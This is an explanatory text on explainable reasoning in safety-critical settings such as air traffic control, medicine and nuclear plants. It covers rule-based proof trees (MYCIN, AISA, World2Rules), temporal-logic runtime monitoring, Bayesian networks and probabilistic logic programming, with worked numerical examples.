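Both methods produce the same proof tree, which links the conclusion to its premises:

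```
A and B are in conflict (rule 4)
|-- they lack horizontal separation (rule 3)
|     |-- gap when they pass: 4 miles (forecast)
|-- they lack vertical separation (rule 2)
|     |-- A will stay at 35,000 feet (rule 1)
|     |     |-- A is at 35,000 feet (transponder)
|     |     |-- no level change on record for A (flight data)
|     |-- B will stay at 35,000 feet (rule 1)
|           |-- B is at 35,000 feet (transponder)
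|           |-- no level change on record for B (flight data)
|-- they pass in six minutes (forecast)
```

To answer "why?", the controller starts at the conclusion and reads down, stopping when satisfied. Suppose the controller has just radioed A to descend but has not entered the instruction in the system. The line "no level change on record for A" then shows where the alert went wrong. The tree helps less with the 4-mile forecast. If a neural network produced that number, the branch ends there and gives no reasons for it.

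To answer "Why not?", the engine needs a record of the conditions that failed. Suppose a third aircraft, C, will pass 2 miles from A but 2,000 feet above it. Rule 4 fails on vertical separation, so the answer is that the vertical gap is 2,000 feet and the limit is 1,000. If several rules could have led to "conflict", a complete answer has to give the failed condition in each. The same method can explain why a remedy was rejected. If a turn is acceptable only when it leaves a gap of at least 5 miles, the left turn fails because it leaves 1.6.

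### MYCIN and the missing reasons

The best-known early program to answer such questions was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals such as "identify the organism" and asked the doctor for any facts it needed. The doctor could reply to any question with WHY.

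In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, then listed three properties of the organism it had already established and the rule it was trying to apply. A second WHY moved up the reasoning tree to the rule that used the category to identify the organism. HOW moved down the tree to show where a fact had come from. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN named the rule responsible. For a laboratory stain result that the doctor had entered, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

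MYCIN generated these explanations automatically. Its programmers built every rule from about 60 basic parts and gave each part an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. It also kept a tree of its goals, recording which rules had succeeded and which clause had made each of the others fail. It attached a number to each conclusion to show how strong the evidence was, but the explanations consisted only of rules and goals.

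William Clancey, one of the researchers, then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program named GUIDON. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) concludes that MYCIN's explanations did surprisingly little for a student. For example, one rule was that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but no rule in the program contained that information, so MYCIN could display the rule but not explain it.

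The omission matters because experts sometimes have to break rules. A doctor who knows about the teeth might still give tetracycline to a child with a deadly infection that no other available drug would treat. A doctor who has only the rule cannot tell whether this is a reasonable exception or a fatal mistake. Similarly, the 1,000-foot rule in air traffic control depends on both aircraft reporting their altitude correctly. A controller who knows this will distrust a 1,000-foot gap if one pilot reports a faulty altimeter, even though the proof tree would still show the aircraft as separated.

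Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions could reflect reasoning that the rule did not record. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because its writer assumed that children are not alcoholics. The order of the rules themselves had no medical basis, since MYCIN tried them by number. A truthful answer to "why did you ask about this first?" would often have been that the rule had a lower number, which describes the computation accurately but is useless to a doctor.

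According to Wallis and Shortliffe, the gaps exist because the rules were designed for efficiency and experts already knew the missing mechanisms. Adding the missing reasons is hard because an explanation has no natural end. The one for tetracycline, for example, can continue down to the chemistry of how the drug binds. Clancey thought an explanation should stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts. Doctors often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed. Some had learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacteria because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a correct rule.

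In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) treated a rule's justification as something like a designer's notes on why people wrote the rule that way and what was wrong with the previous version, and no longer as an objective proof that the rule is correct. Clancey also came to think that no system is a "glass box" in itself, because whether users can understand it depends on how its design fits their practices. This sensibly corrects the idea that printing the rules makes a system understandable. Printed rules still help, though, since a user who knows the field can often supply the reasons.

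### Rules about time

Rules 1 to 4 mention time only in passing, but many safety requirements concern what happens over a period. Temporal logic adds operators for this, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic applies them to measured quantities and gives each a time window. The requirement that A and B stay separated for the next eight minutes becomes

G[0,8] (h ≥ 5 or v ≥ 1000)

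where G means "always", h is the horizontal gap in nautical miles and v is the vertical gap in feet. Runtime monitoring means checking a formula like this against data from a running system, as opposed to proving in advance that the system can never violate it.

A monitor can also calculate by how much the system satisfies or violates the formula. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes the arithmetic for the software tool of the same name. For a condition such as "h is at least 5", the margin is h − 5. For "or", it is the larger of the two margins, because only one condition has to be satisfied. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the time window, because the condition must hold throughout. The system satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

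Miles and feet need a common scale before anyone can compare them. One way is to divide each gap by its own minimum:

margin = min over the next 8 minutes of max(h/5 − 1, v/1000 − 1)

When the airliners pass, h is 4 and v is 0, so the two values are −0.2 and −1. The larger is −0.2, and no other moment is worse, so this is the margin, a shortfall of one fifth of the minimum, or one mile. The right turn raises the margin to +0.9, and the left turn lowers it to −0.68. A controller could use these numbers to compare remedies, but they depend on the engineer's choice of scale, which here makes one missing mile as bad as 200 missing feet.

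The formula also refers to eight minutes that have not happened yet. RTAMT evaluates formulas about the future only after the window has closed, which is fine for an audit but too late to prevent a collision. To give a warning, the monitor has to evaluate the formula on a forecast, so its verdict is only as reliable as that forecast.

Stratan and Mandrioli (2025) point out in *Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL* that an ordinary monitor reports only that a violation occurred. Engineers also want to know the cause, and researchers have developed ways to find the part of the data that explains the failure. In an example from *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), a car must start slowing down within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20 and the car is still accelerating at time 25, so the formula fails. The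 method works inwards from "always" to the moments and the clause responsible, finding that the car was too fast from time 20 and that "slows down within 5" was false. It also reveals later violations, which simpler monitors mask because an "always" formula that has failed once stays failed. For the airliners, the same procedure would identify minute six and both halves of the "or", since 4 is less than 5 and 0 is less than 1,000.

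*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to what controllers and pilots say to each other. Speech recognition turns the radio traffic into text, and a language model turns the text into facts, such as "the controller told this aircraft to descend to 12,000 feet". The software then checks these facts and the aircraft positions against formulas based on international procedures. One formula requires a pilot to read an instruction back within 30 seconds. The verdict stays "inconclusive" until the time is up. If the pilot has not done so by then, the monitor reports the broken obligation and the observations behind it. The system is a gray box because it uses learned models to transcribe and interpret speech, but explicit rules to check for violations.

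The formulas gave the right verdict in all 1,495 artificial cases, which the team created by altering real events, for example by deleting a pilot's reply or delaying it until half a second past the deadline. This shows that the programmers coded the formulas correctly, though the cases covered only five of the eight families of rules. Correct formulas can still give a wrong verdict if the system gets the pilot's words wrong, and the complete system was less accurate. On three busy hours of real traffic at an airport near Pittsburgh, it found 11 of 12 violations and raised three false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that were right with the share of violations found on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85. With a different language model and the same formulas, the score fell as low as 0.36.

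Luvini and colleagues also replayed the Überlingen collision from the investigators' report. Thirty-one seconds before impact, the monitor flagged that the Tupolev was descending against a TCAS II command to climb. Two seconds later it flagged the controller's repeated instruction to descend. In a replay of a 2006 crash that killed 49 people in Lexington, Kentucky, it detected 19 seconds before the crash that the airliner was taking off from the wrong runway. But the team chose the accidents knowing what had gone wrong, and nobody has yet tested the system with working controllers.

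### AISA: a rule-based picture of a sector

AISA, a European research project that ended in 2022, tried to give software a picture of an entire sector, the block of airspace that an air traffic controller manages. The system stored this picture as a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which labelled links connect aircraft to their routes, altitudes and instructions. It used rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language, to draw conclusions from the graph. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, the project automated 46 of the 57 controller tasks it had selected, and the system took about five seconds to process one traffic picture.

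Most of the rules are simple enough to check by hand. To determine whether a climbing aircraft will reach its required altitude before it leaves the sector, the software divides the remaining height by the time to the exit point and compares the result with the current rate of climb. An aircraft less than two minutes from the boundary is due to be handed over to the next controller. For conflict detection, however, a learned module predicts how close each pair of aircraft will come, and the rules filter its output. In CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, project coordinator Tomislav Radišić explains that the graph can also show when a conflict reported by an automated tool is not real.

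*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) compared the software with 20 licensed controllers at skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company. The controllers worked through simulated traffic, including aircraft that deliberately ignored instructions, and the researchers analysed 20 randomly chosen exercises.

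| What the controller or software had to notice | Occasions | Missed by controllers | Missed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft not following instructions | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Aircraft due for handover | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Aircraft that had made first contact | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Routes affected by restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Aircraft in conflict | 78 | 16 | 10 |

The software's only misses came from the learned module, which had the harder task. It had to predict the future, while the rules mostly compared recorded numbers with each other. The misses therefore don't show that rules are better than learning. CORDIS reports an accuracy of 70% for the module, lower than the 87% in this sample.

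The comparison with people is also rougher than the table suggests. The controllers were using an unfamiliar simulator without some of their usual alarms, and each was also doing a colleague's planning work. The standards differed too, since a controller was counted as missing a conflict if the short-term alarm went off, while the software was counted as missing one if it predicted too wide a gap. The table also leaves out false alarms. Before the experiment, CANSO's *Skyguide evaluating Artificial Intelligence to automate ATCO monitoring tasks* had described a further aim, to find out whether software and controllers would give similar reasons for their conclusions, but the table covers only the conclusions.

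Even correct and fully traceable alerts can be a burden. Samardžić and colleagues warn that notifying controllers of everything immediately could take up attention they need elsewhere. The project's assessments suggested limiting warnings to urgent matters and making other information available less intrusively.

### World2Rules: learning the rules from accidents

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and AISA. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes software that learns its rules from reports of accidents and near misses at airports and from records of ordinary traffic. The software produces a list of readable rules for recognising when two aircraft on or near a runway are in danger of colliding.

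A language model first extracts facts from each report, using a fixed vocabulary of 13 relations such as "is landing on" and "is crossing". A similar model does the same for images of normal traffic. Because these models make mistakes, the method filters their output. It pairs each accident report with a normal scene and uses a logic program to search for rules that cover the accident but not the normal scene. If no such rules exist, it discards the pair. It then adds the remaining pairs one at a time, keeping each only if some set of rules still fits everything accepted so far, though it may drop a few examples to make this possible. Finally, it deletes rules that explain very few accidents.

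From 300 reports, the method learned 15 rules. One of them reads:

collision(V0, V1) :- landing_runway(V1, V2), cross_runway(V0, V2)

In English, V0 and V1 are in danger of colliding if V1 is landing on a runway that V0 is crossing.

The researchers tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real, which contained 44 dangerous cases and 44 safe ones. The rules caught 39 of the dangerous cases with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules that a language model wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%. Rules from a single pass of the logic program, without the repeated checks, scored 50.8%, so the checks clearly helped. People had prepared the facts for the test by hand, so the score measures the rules and not the software's ability to recognise a situation from raw data. A handwritten set of rules got every case right. The researchers wrote it to check that their vocabulary could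 express the test cases, so the comparison is not fair, but it suggests that experts with enough time could still do better in such a small domain.

### Where logic breaks

An inference engine usually treats anything it cannot prove as false. Rule 1 relies on this when it assumes that an aircraft with no recorded level change will stay level. Luvini and colleagues note a similar problem in their data, where a missing clearance may mean that the controller never gave it or gave it before the recording began. The data also lack controllers' unspoken plans. Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AWARE* describes a later European project, scheduled to run until November 2026, to develop an assistant that takes account of the controller's intentions.

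Missing rules are harder to notice than missing facts. A controller can find a false line in a proof tree, but the system produces no tree for a danger that no rule covers. World2Rules missed five of its 44 dangerous cases this way, and reading its 15 rules would not have warned anyone.

Rules can also contradict each other, as the Tupolev crew's two instructions did at Überlingen. Strict logic cannot resolve this, because anything follows from a contradiction. Engineers therefore rank the rules, and Luvini and colleagues include a formula that prohibits a controller from ordering an immediate descent while a TCAS II command is active. The ranking had to come from the aviation authorities. A proof tree can show which rule took priority but not why it was ranked higher, which is another of the reasons Clancey found missing.

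Some proofs are too long for anyone to check during a shift. The proof tree for one conflict fits on a screen, but a proof that a sector contains no conflicts has to cover every pair of aircraft. One of the AISA exercises had 27 aircraft, which makes 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs, each with its own failed conditions. In practice the controller would have to trust the engine, much as with a black box, although an investigator could still go through the proof afterwards.

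A short, clear rule can also be wrong. The World2Rules example does not mention time or distance, because the method cannot yet represent how a situation develops. Controllers routinely let one aircraft cross a runway behind another that has just landed and rolled past. If the facts still list the aircraft that landed as "landing", the rule will produce a false alarm. An expert could see this fault by reading the rule and add a condition to fix it, which would be much harder with a neural network. But somebody has to check the rule, and people may see little reason to do so when it is simple and made no errors on 44 safe cases.

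Finally, rules with numerical limits treat nearly identical cases as opposites. In one MYCIN rule, a spinal fluid protein reading of 40 was evidence against bacterial meningitis, and a reading of 41 was evidence for it. The expert behind the rule thought much more loosely, in terms of low and high values. For the two airliners, a forecast gap of 4.9 miles counts as a conflict and one of 5.1 does not, even though a six-minute forecast can easily be wrong by more than 0.2 miles. The margin from temporal logic helps a little, because a value of +0.02 shows the controller that the forecast gap is barely above the limit. But the margin measures only the distance to the limit, and the controller also needs to know how likely the aircraft are to breach it.

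## Probabilistic reasoning: weighing evidence in a form people can check

The probability that two aircraft will pass too close changes only slightly between forecasts of 4.9 and 5.1 miles, whereas a fixed 5-mile limit separates them into different cases. Suppose the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mile, so that about two thirds of forecasts are right to within a mile. A forecast of 4.9 miles then means a 54% chance that the aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other, and a forecast of 5.1 means a 46% chance. For the two airliners, with a forecast gap of 4 miles, the chance is 84%.

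These percentages hold only if every gap was equally likely before the forecast. In real traffic, controllers and route planners keep most aircraft well apart, so a worrying forecast is more likely to be a false alarm than the bell curve alone suggests. Bayes' rule corrects for this by combining how common an event is with how strongly the evidence points to it.

### What one alert is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

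odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the statement is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the statement is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose that one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict, and that an alerting tool detects 95% of conflicts but also goes off for 1% of safe pairs. The starting odds of a conflict are 1/999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95. After an alert, the odds are 95/999, or about 0.095, which is a probability of 8.7%.

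Counting gives the same answer. Among 100,000 pairs, 100 are in conflict, and the tool detects 95 of them. It also raises alerts for 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs. So 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real.

The 95% figure is the chance of an alert given a conflict, but the controller needs the chance of a conflict given an alert, which is much lower. The alert is still useful because a conflict is 87 times more likely after an alert than before, and the search narrows from 100,000 pairs to about 1,100. That is a good reason to look at the radar picture, but not to turn an aircraft without looking.

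Suppose a second tool detects 80% of conflicts and goes off for 4% of safe pairs, so its alert is 20 times as likely for a pair in conflict as for a safe pair. If it also goes off, and the two tools make their mistakes independently, the odds of a conflict become 0.095 × 20 = 1.9, and the probability rises to about 65%.

### Two warnings from one radar

That last step fails if both tools use the same radar. The first tool's false alerts may come from errors in the radar track, and a second tool using the same track will tend to repeat them.

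Of the first tool's 1,094 alerts, 95 are real and 999 are false. The second tool confirms 80% of the real ones, which is 76. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it also confirms 4% of the false ones, which is 40, so 76 of the 116 double alerts are real. But if the shared track makes it go off for 80% of the false ones too, it confirms about 799 of them, and only 76 of the 875 double alerts are real. That is 8.7%, the same as for the first tool alone. The second alert then adds no information, and a controller who multiplied the odds by 20 would be badly overconfident.

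Real cases usually lie between these extremes. If the second tool repeats half of the first tool's false alerts, its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the probability rises only to 13%. Two good tools will often agree because both respond to real conflicts, so agreement alone doesn't indicate a problem. A problem arises when they also make the same mistakes, which can be hard to spot from the control desk because the tools may come from different companies and look nothing alike. Even satellite-based position reports overlap with radar data, because the aircraft supplies the same altimeter reading to both.

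### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network records which evidence depends on which causes, so that a computer can combine many pieces of evidence without this kind of double counting. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the computer scientist Judea Pearl laid the groundwork in 1988.

For a smoke warning from an aircraft's cargo hold, the network has three nodes, one for each thing that may or may not be true: a fire, a faulty sensor and a warning. Arrows run from causes to effects, so one goes from "fire" to "warning" and another from "faulty sensor" to "warning". The arrows must not form a loop.

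Each node also has a table of probabilities. A node without incoming arrows needs only a starting probability, or prior. Suppose that there is a fire on one flight in 1,000 (far more than in real life) and a faulty sensor on one in 100. The warning node needs a probability for every combination of its causes, as in the third column here:

| State of the hold | Flights per million | Chance of a warning | Warnings |
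|---|---|---|---|
| No fire, working sensor | 989,010 | 0.1% | 989 |
| Fire, working sensor | 990 | 95% | 941 |
| No fire, faulty sensor | 9,990 | 50% | 4,995 |
| Fire, faulty sensor | 10 | 97% | 10 |

When a warning appears, the computer keeps only the cases that contain one and recalculates the probabilities. Of these 6,935 cases, 951 include a fire, so the probability of fire rises from 0.1% to about 14%. The probability of a faulty sensor also rises, from 1% to 72%.

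Suppose the crew then confirms that the sensor is faulty. Only the last two rows still apply, and 10 of their 5,005 warnings come with a fire, so the probability of fire drops to 0.2%. The fault has "explained away" the warning. Fire and sensor faults are independent in this network, but once a warning has occurred, evidence for one makes the other less likely. A simple list of rules handles this badly, because a rule that goes from "warning" to "possible fire" does not weaken when another rule points to a different cause.

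The same network can reason from cause to effect or from effect to cause, which *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (2026) calls prediction and diagnosis. The paper also mentions that a network can recommend an action if it has extra nodes for decisions and for how good or bad each outcome would be.

The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities that have to be specified. A complete table for 20 yes-or-no variables needs more than a million, while a network in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 160. Large networks are still hard to build and check. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes networks as manageable when small, but inadequate for representing the full range of conditions in which an AI system has to work.

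### What an operator can check

A bare "65%" is no easier to check than a bare "turn right 10 degrees". The advantage of Bayes' rule is that a display can break the figure down. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so every piece of evidence gets a weight, and the weights add up like entries in an account. With ten times the base-10 logarithm, a unit that Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, the double alert looks like this:

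| Entry | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, 1 pair in 1,000 | 1/999 | −30.0 |
| Alert from the first tool | 95 | +19.8 |
| Alert from the second tool | 20 | +13.0 |
| Total | 1.9 | +2.8 |

A total of zero means even odds, and every 10 points added multiplies the odds by ten. Controllers can now dispute a particular line, much as they could find the false line in a proof tree. A controller who knows that both tools use the same radar can strike out the +13.0, which leaves a total of −10.2, or a probability of 8.7%. Few controllers would want to add logarithms during a shift, but bars of different lengths could show the same information.

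A network can also compute the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of states for all the unobserved variables. *BayesL* (2025) describes a language for querying a network this way. In one of its examples, a printer produces nothing, and the user asks for the most likely state of the network connection and print settings. The result is that the connection is fine and the computer has no local printer set up. The user can then add that the application is working and ask again.

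Showing only the most probable explanation can be dangerous in a safety-critical setting. For the cargo hold, that explanation is "faulty sensor, no fire", with a probability of 72%. A crew that saw only this might relax, even though there is a 14% chance of fire, which is too high to ignore over an ocean. The display should therefore also show any unlikely explanation that would be disastrous if true.

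Showing which further reading would change the conclusion also helps. Suppose the hold has a separate heat sensor that reads high in 90% of fires and in 3% of other cases. A high reading would raise the probability of fire from 14% to 83%, and a normal one would lower it to under 2%. The computer can work out both results before anyone looks at the sensor, so it can show the crew that they should check this reading first.

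Another kind of explanation leaves out the probabilities. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) defines a reason as a logical condition that the case satisfies and that guarantees the decision. Its example is a network that diagnoses a disease from a scan, heart rate and blood pressure. A list of all the patient's readings would qualify as a reason, but an uninformative one. If the scan and blood pressure guarantee the diagnosis at any heart rate, a better reason omits heart rate. A doctor who doubts the heart monitor can then see that a wrong heart rate wouldn't change the network's diagnosis.

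### Diagnosing faults in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants suit this method because engineers know a lot about causes and effects there but have few real accidents to learn from. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Key Nuclear Power Plant Systems and Equipment*, combined failure tables, fault trees and operators' experience into a knowledge graph, then converted the graph into a Bayesian network. The network's arrows run from faults to symptoms, for example from a broken pipe to the pressure in the containment building. The team estimated the probabilities from data, while experts added and removed arrows to keep the network consistent with physics.

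The data came from a full-scope simulator of one commercial plant. The test covered three leaks in the reactor's cooling system, and small leaks were the hardest to identify. For small leaks, the network had a recall of 0.80 (the share of faults it identified) and a precision of 0.83 (the share of its diagnoses that were right). The researchers also tried a signed directed graph, which had the same arrows but recorded only whether each cause raises or lowers a reading. Its recall was nearly as good, at 0.77, but its precision was only 0.40. The arrows and signs were therefore enough to identify most small leaks, and adding probabilities mainly helped rule out wrong diagnoses.

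The best purely data-driven method was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences of readings. Its F1 score was 0.97 on leaks of the original severity but 0.62 on small leaks, where the Bayesian network scored 0.79. The Bayesian network's advantage on small leaks matters because an early warning is most useful while a leak is small.

However, the network had a serious weakness that the average does not show. It recognised only about 49% of small breaks in the hot leg, the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor. It misclassified the others as leaks in the charging line, which supplies water to the cooling system. Pressure and radioactivity in the containment building would normally separate the two faults, but a small break had not yet changed either reading. The failure is understandable because the network had to rely mainly on the water level in the pressurizer, which both faults affect.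 A display that showed the two candidates side by side, with the containment readings that would separate them, could show the operator what to watch next.

The priors are also questionable. They were 0.329, 0.337 and 0.334, nearly a third for each fault, which seems to reflect the mix of simulated cases more than how often each fault occurs in a real plant. If charging-line leaks were ten times as common as hot-leg breaks, evidence that fits both equally well should give probabilities of 91% and 9%, not 50% each. The operator would then have even more reason to keep the hot-leg break in mind, because it is a loss-of-coolant accident.

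Cui and colleagues also applied the method to a hot motor in a cooling-water pump. The network assigned a probability of 75% to an insulation fault and 6% to a cooling-water failure. The second figure was low partly because the pressure readings that such a failure would disturb were normal. Good diagnosticians also count a missing symptom as evidence against a cause. Cui and colleagues argue that seeing the reasons for a diagnosis helps operators decide with confidence, but they report no test with operators.

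*A Bayesian Network Approach to Predicting Severity Status in Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (2025) uses a Bayesian network to estimate how severe an accident is. The study covers two kinds of accident, a loss of coolant and a broken steam line, using 1,217 simulated samples. Predicted severity closely matched actual severity, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. If a sensor fails, the network can still make a prediction by averaging over the values the missing reading might have had. When the researchers removed 18 readings one at a time in the loss-of-coolant case, 15 of the removals made almost no difference. Removing the leak rate or the flow of emergency cooling water made the predictions worse.

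The paper ranks readings by how much each reduces uncertainty about severity, but such rankings can easily mislead. Pressurizer level, the reading that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, ranked near the bottom for a loss of coolant and at the top for a broken steam line. The paper attributes the low rank to overlap with other readings, such as the flow of injected water. A low rank may therefore mean only that other instruments provide the same information, and an operator who has lost those instruments will need the low-ranked one.

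The network also slightly underestimated severity in some cases, which in a reactor is more dangerous than overestimating it. Dividing each reading into ten levels smooths out extreme values, and the simulated data may contain too few catastrophes.

Neither paper shows whether such a diagnosis helps operators. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, have designed a display for that purpose. It shows the leading diagnosis, the plant systems that contributed most to it, the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically, and whether the conditions for starting the matching emergency-prevention procedure are met. It also flags faulty sensors. Operators can click to open a list of other candidates with confidence levels. This keeps the screen tidy, but if two candidates were as close as the small leaks above,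 it would hide how close they are, which is the most important fact. Cho and Lee have not yet evaluated the display with operators.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups and gave each group three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a support system that combined a Bayesian network with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The group with paper procedures and colour-coded alarm priorities rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs. This suggests that operators may not prefer the more advanced tool, but ratings are a weak measure of safety, and the paper leaves the comparison of performance for later.

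*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a system for light aircraft in which a neural network assigns probabilities to possible faults. A language model then writes a report giving the most likely fault, the sensor evidence and the reasons for excluding the alternatives. The report may read much like one from a Bayesian network, but its written reasons are not the steps that produced the probabilities, so a mechanic cannot use them to recalculate a figure such as 80% or 90%.

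### Showing pilots how sure the system is

A system can report its uncertainty without giving reasons. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis may worsen the problem.

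Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the decision aid was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls from icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

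An overall reliability figure is a kind of base rate, so it gives pilots the same reason to trust the aid on every approach, including those where its answer is little more than a guess. The updated display let pilots treat those approaches differently, although the network remained a black box. The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing pilots the system's confidence, but it doesn't suggest that they need to see how the system reached its answer.

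Later research mostly agrees. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, review studies of AI advice and conclude that showing the AI's confidence has repeatedly helped people rely on it appropriately, whereas explanations have had mixed results and can lead to blind trust. They add that most such experiments used simple, artificial tasks and people without special expertise. The 2006 study is therefore more valuable than its age suggests, because it tested professional pilots in a realistic simulator. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the benefit depends on well-calibrated confidence scores, which are hard to achieve because a model can be highly confident and wrong.

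### Where the numbers go wrong

Engineers can test calibration by collecting all the alerts that carried a figure of about 70% and counting how many turned out to be real. Of 200 such alerts, about 140 should have been real. If only 100 were, the system is overconfident, perhaps because it counts the same evidence twice. Good calibration isn't enough, though. In the earlier example, a system that gave every pair of aircraft a 0.1% chance of conflict would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would never single out a pair.

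A system can also lose its calibration when it moves to a sector where conflicts are more or less common. Where one pair in 1,000 was in conflict, alerts from both tools meant a 65% probability of conflict. The same two alerts mean a 16% probability in a quiet sector with one conflict per 10,000 pairs, and a 95% probability where one pair in 100 is in conflict.

The same figures show how far an invented prior can distort the conclusion. Engineers can often count false alerts, but for rare faults they may have to ask experts for a starting probability, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The best defence is to show the operator how the conclusion changes across the range of plausible priors. The prior hardly matters if the probability of a fault stays above 90% throughout, but if it runs from 16% to 95%, the 65% on the screen depends mostly on the expert's guess.

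A prior of zero is worse, because no amount of evidence can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Engineers can break the rule by accident if they estimate probabilities by simple counting, which assigns zero to any combination that never occurred in the data. A fault that nobody included in the network also has, in effect, a prior of zero. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes the need for fault models as the main disadvantage of probabilistic diagnosis. When an unfamiliar fault occurs, the network divides the probability among the faults it includes, and its leading candidate may look convincing.

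Mistakes in the arrows are harder to notice than mistakes in the numbers. The cargo-hold network assumes that fires and sensor faults are unrelated, but a fire could burn through the sensor's wiring. If this happens in 30% of fires, the network needs another arrow, from "fire" to "faulty sensor". With that arrow, the probability of fire after a warning is still about 14%, so checking the warnings alone would not reveal the mistake. But after the crew confirms that the sensor is faulty, the probability of fire is 5.5%, and the network without the arrow would falsely reassure them by putting it at 0.2%.

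People can misread even a correct probability. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and the most common reply was 95%.

In experiments that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published in 1995, students reasoned correctly about such problems 16% of the time when they received percentages and 46% of the time when they received counts of people. This favours a display that reads "about 9 of every 100 alerts like this one are real" over one that reads "8.7%". But even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, and a controller would also need to know whether "like this one" covers all alerts at the centre or only those for two airliners in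 level flight on crossing tracks.

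## Systems that combine a learned model with explicit reasoning

Rules and Bayesian networks need facts as input. A transponder supplies some of these directly, such as an aircraft's altitude, but a camera supplies only pixels, and engineers have never managed to write rules that reliably turn pixels into a fact like "there is a person on the grass". They usually use a neural network to turn sensor data into facts with probabilities attached, then apply explicit rules to those facts to reach a conclusion. This combination, called a neuro-symbolic system, is the most common kind of gray box.

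Suppose a delivery drone has to choose a place to land. From a camera image of one patch of ground, its network estimates a probability of 0.1 that there are people on it, 0.2 that there is water and 0.05 that it slopes steeply. Any one of these makes the patch unsafe. Written as a program, with ":-" meaning "if", this becomes:

```
0.1::people.
0.2::water.
0.05::steep.
unsafe :- people.
unsafe :- water.
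unsafe :- steep.
```

### What the probabilities mean

Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, define exactly what such a program means. Imagine tossing a weighted coin for each fact, keeping the facts that come up true, and applying the rules to them as in ordinary logic. The probability of a conclusion is the chance that the rules can prove it from the facts that remain. Each possible outcome of the tosses is called a world, and because the tosses are independent, its probability is a simple product:

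P(world) = product of p for each true fact × product of (1 − p) for each false fact

P(conclusion) = sum of P(world) over all worlds in which the rules prove it

Three facts give eight possible worlds. The patch is safe only in the one where all three facts are false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The probability that the patch is unsafe is therefore 0.316.

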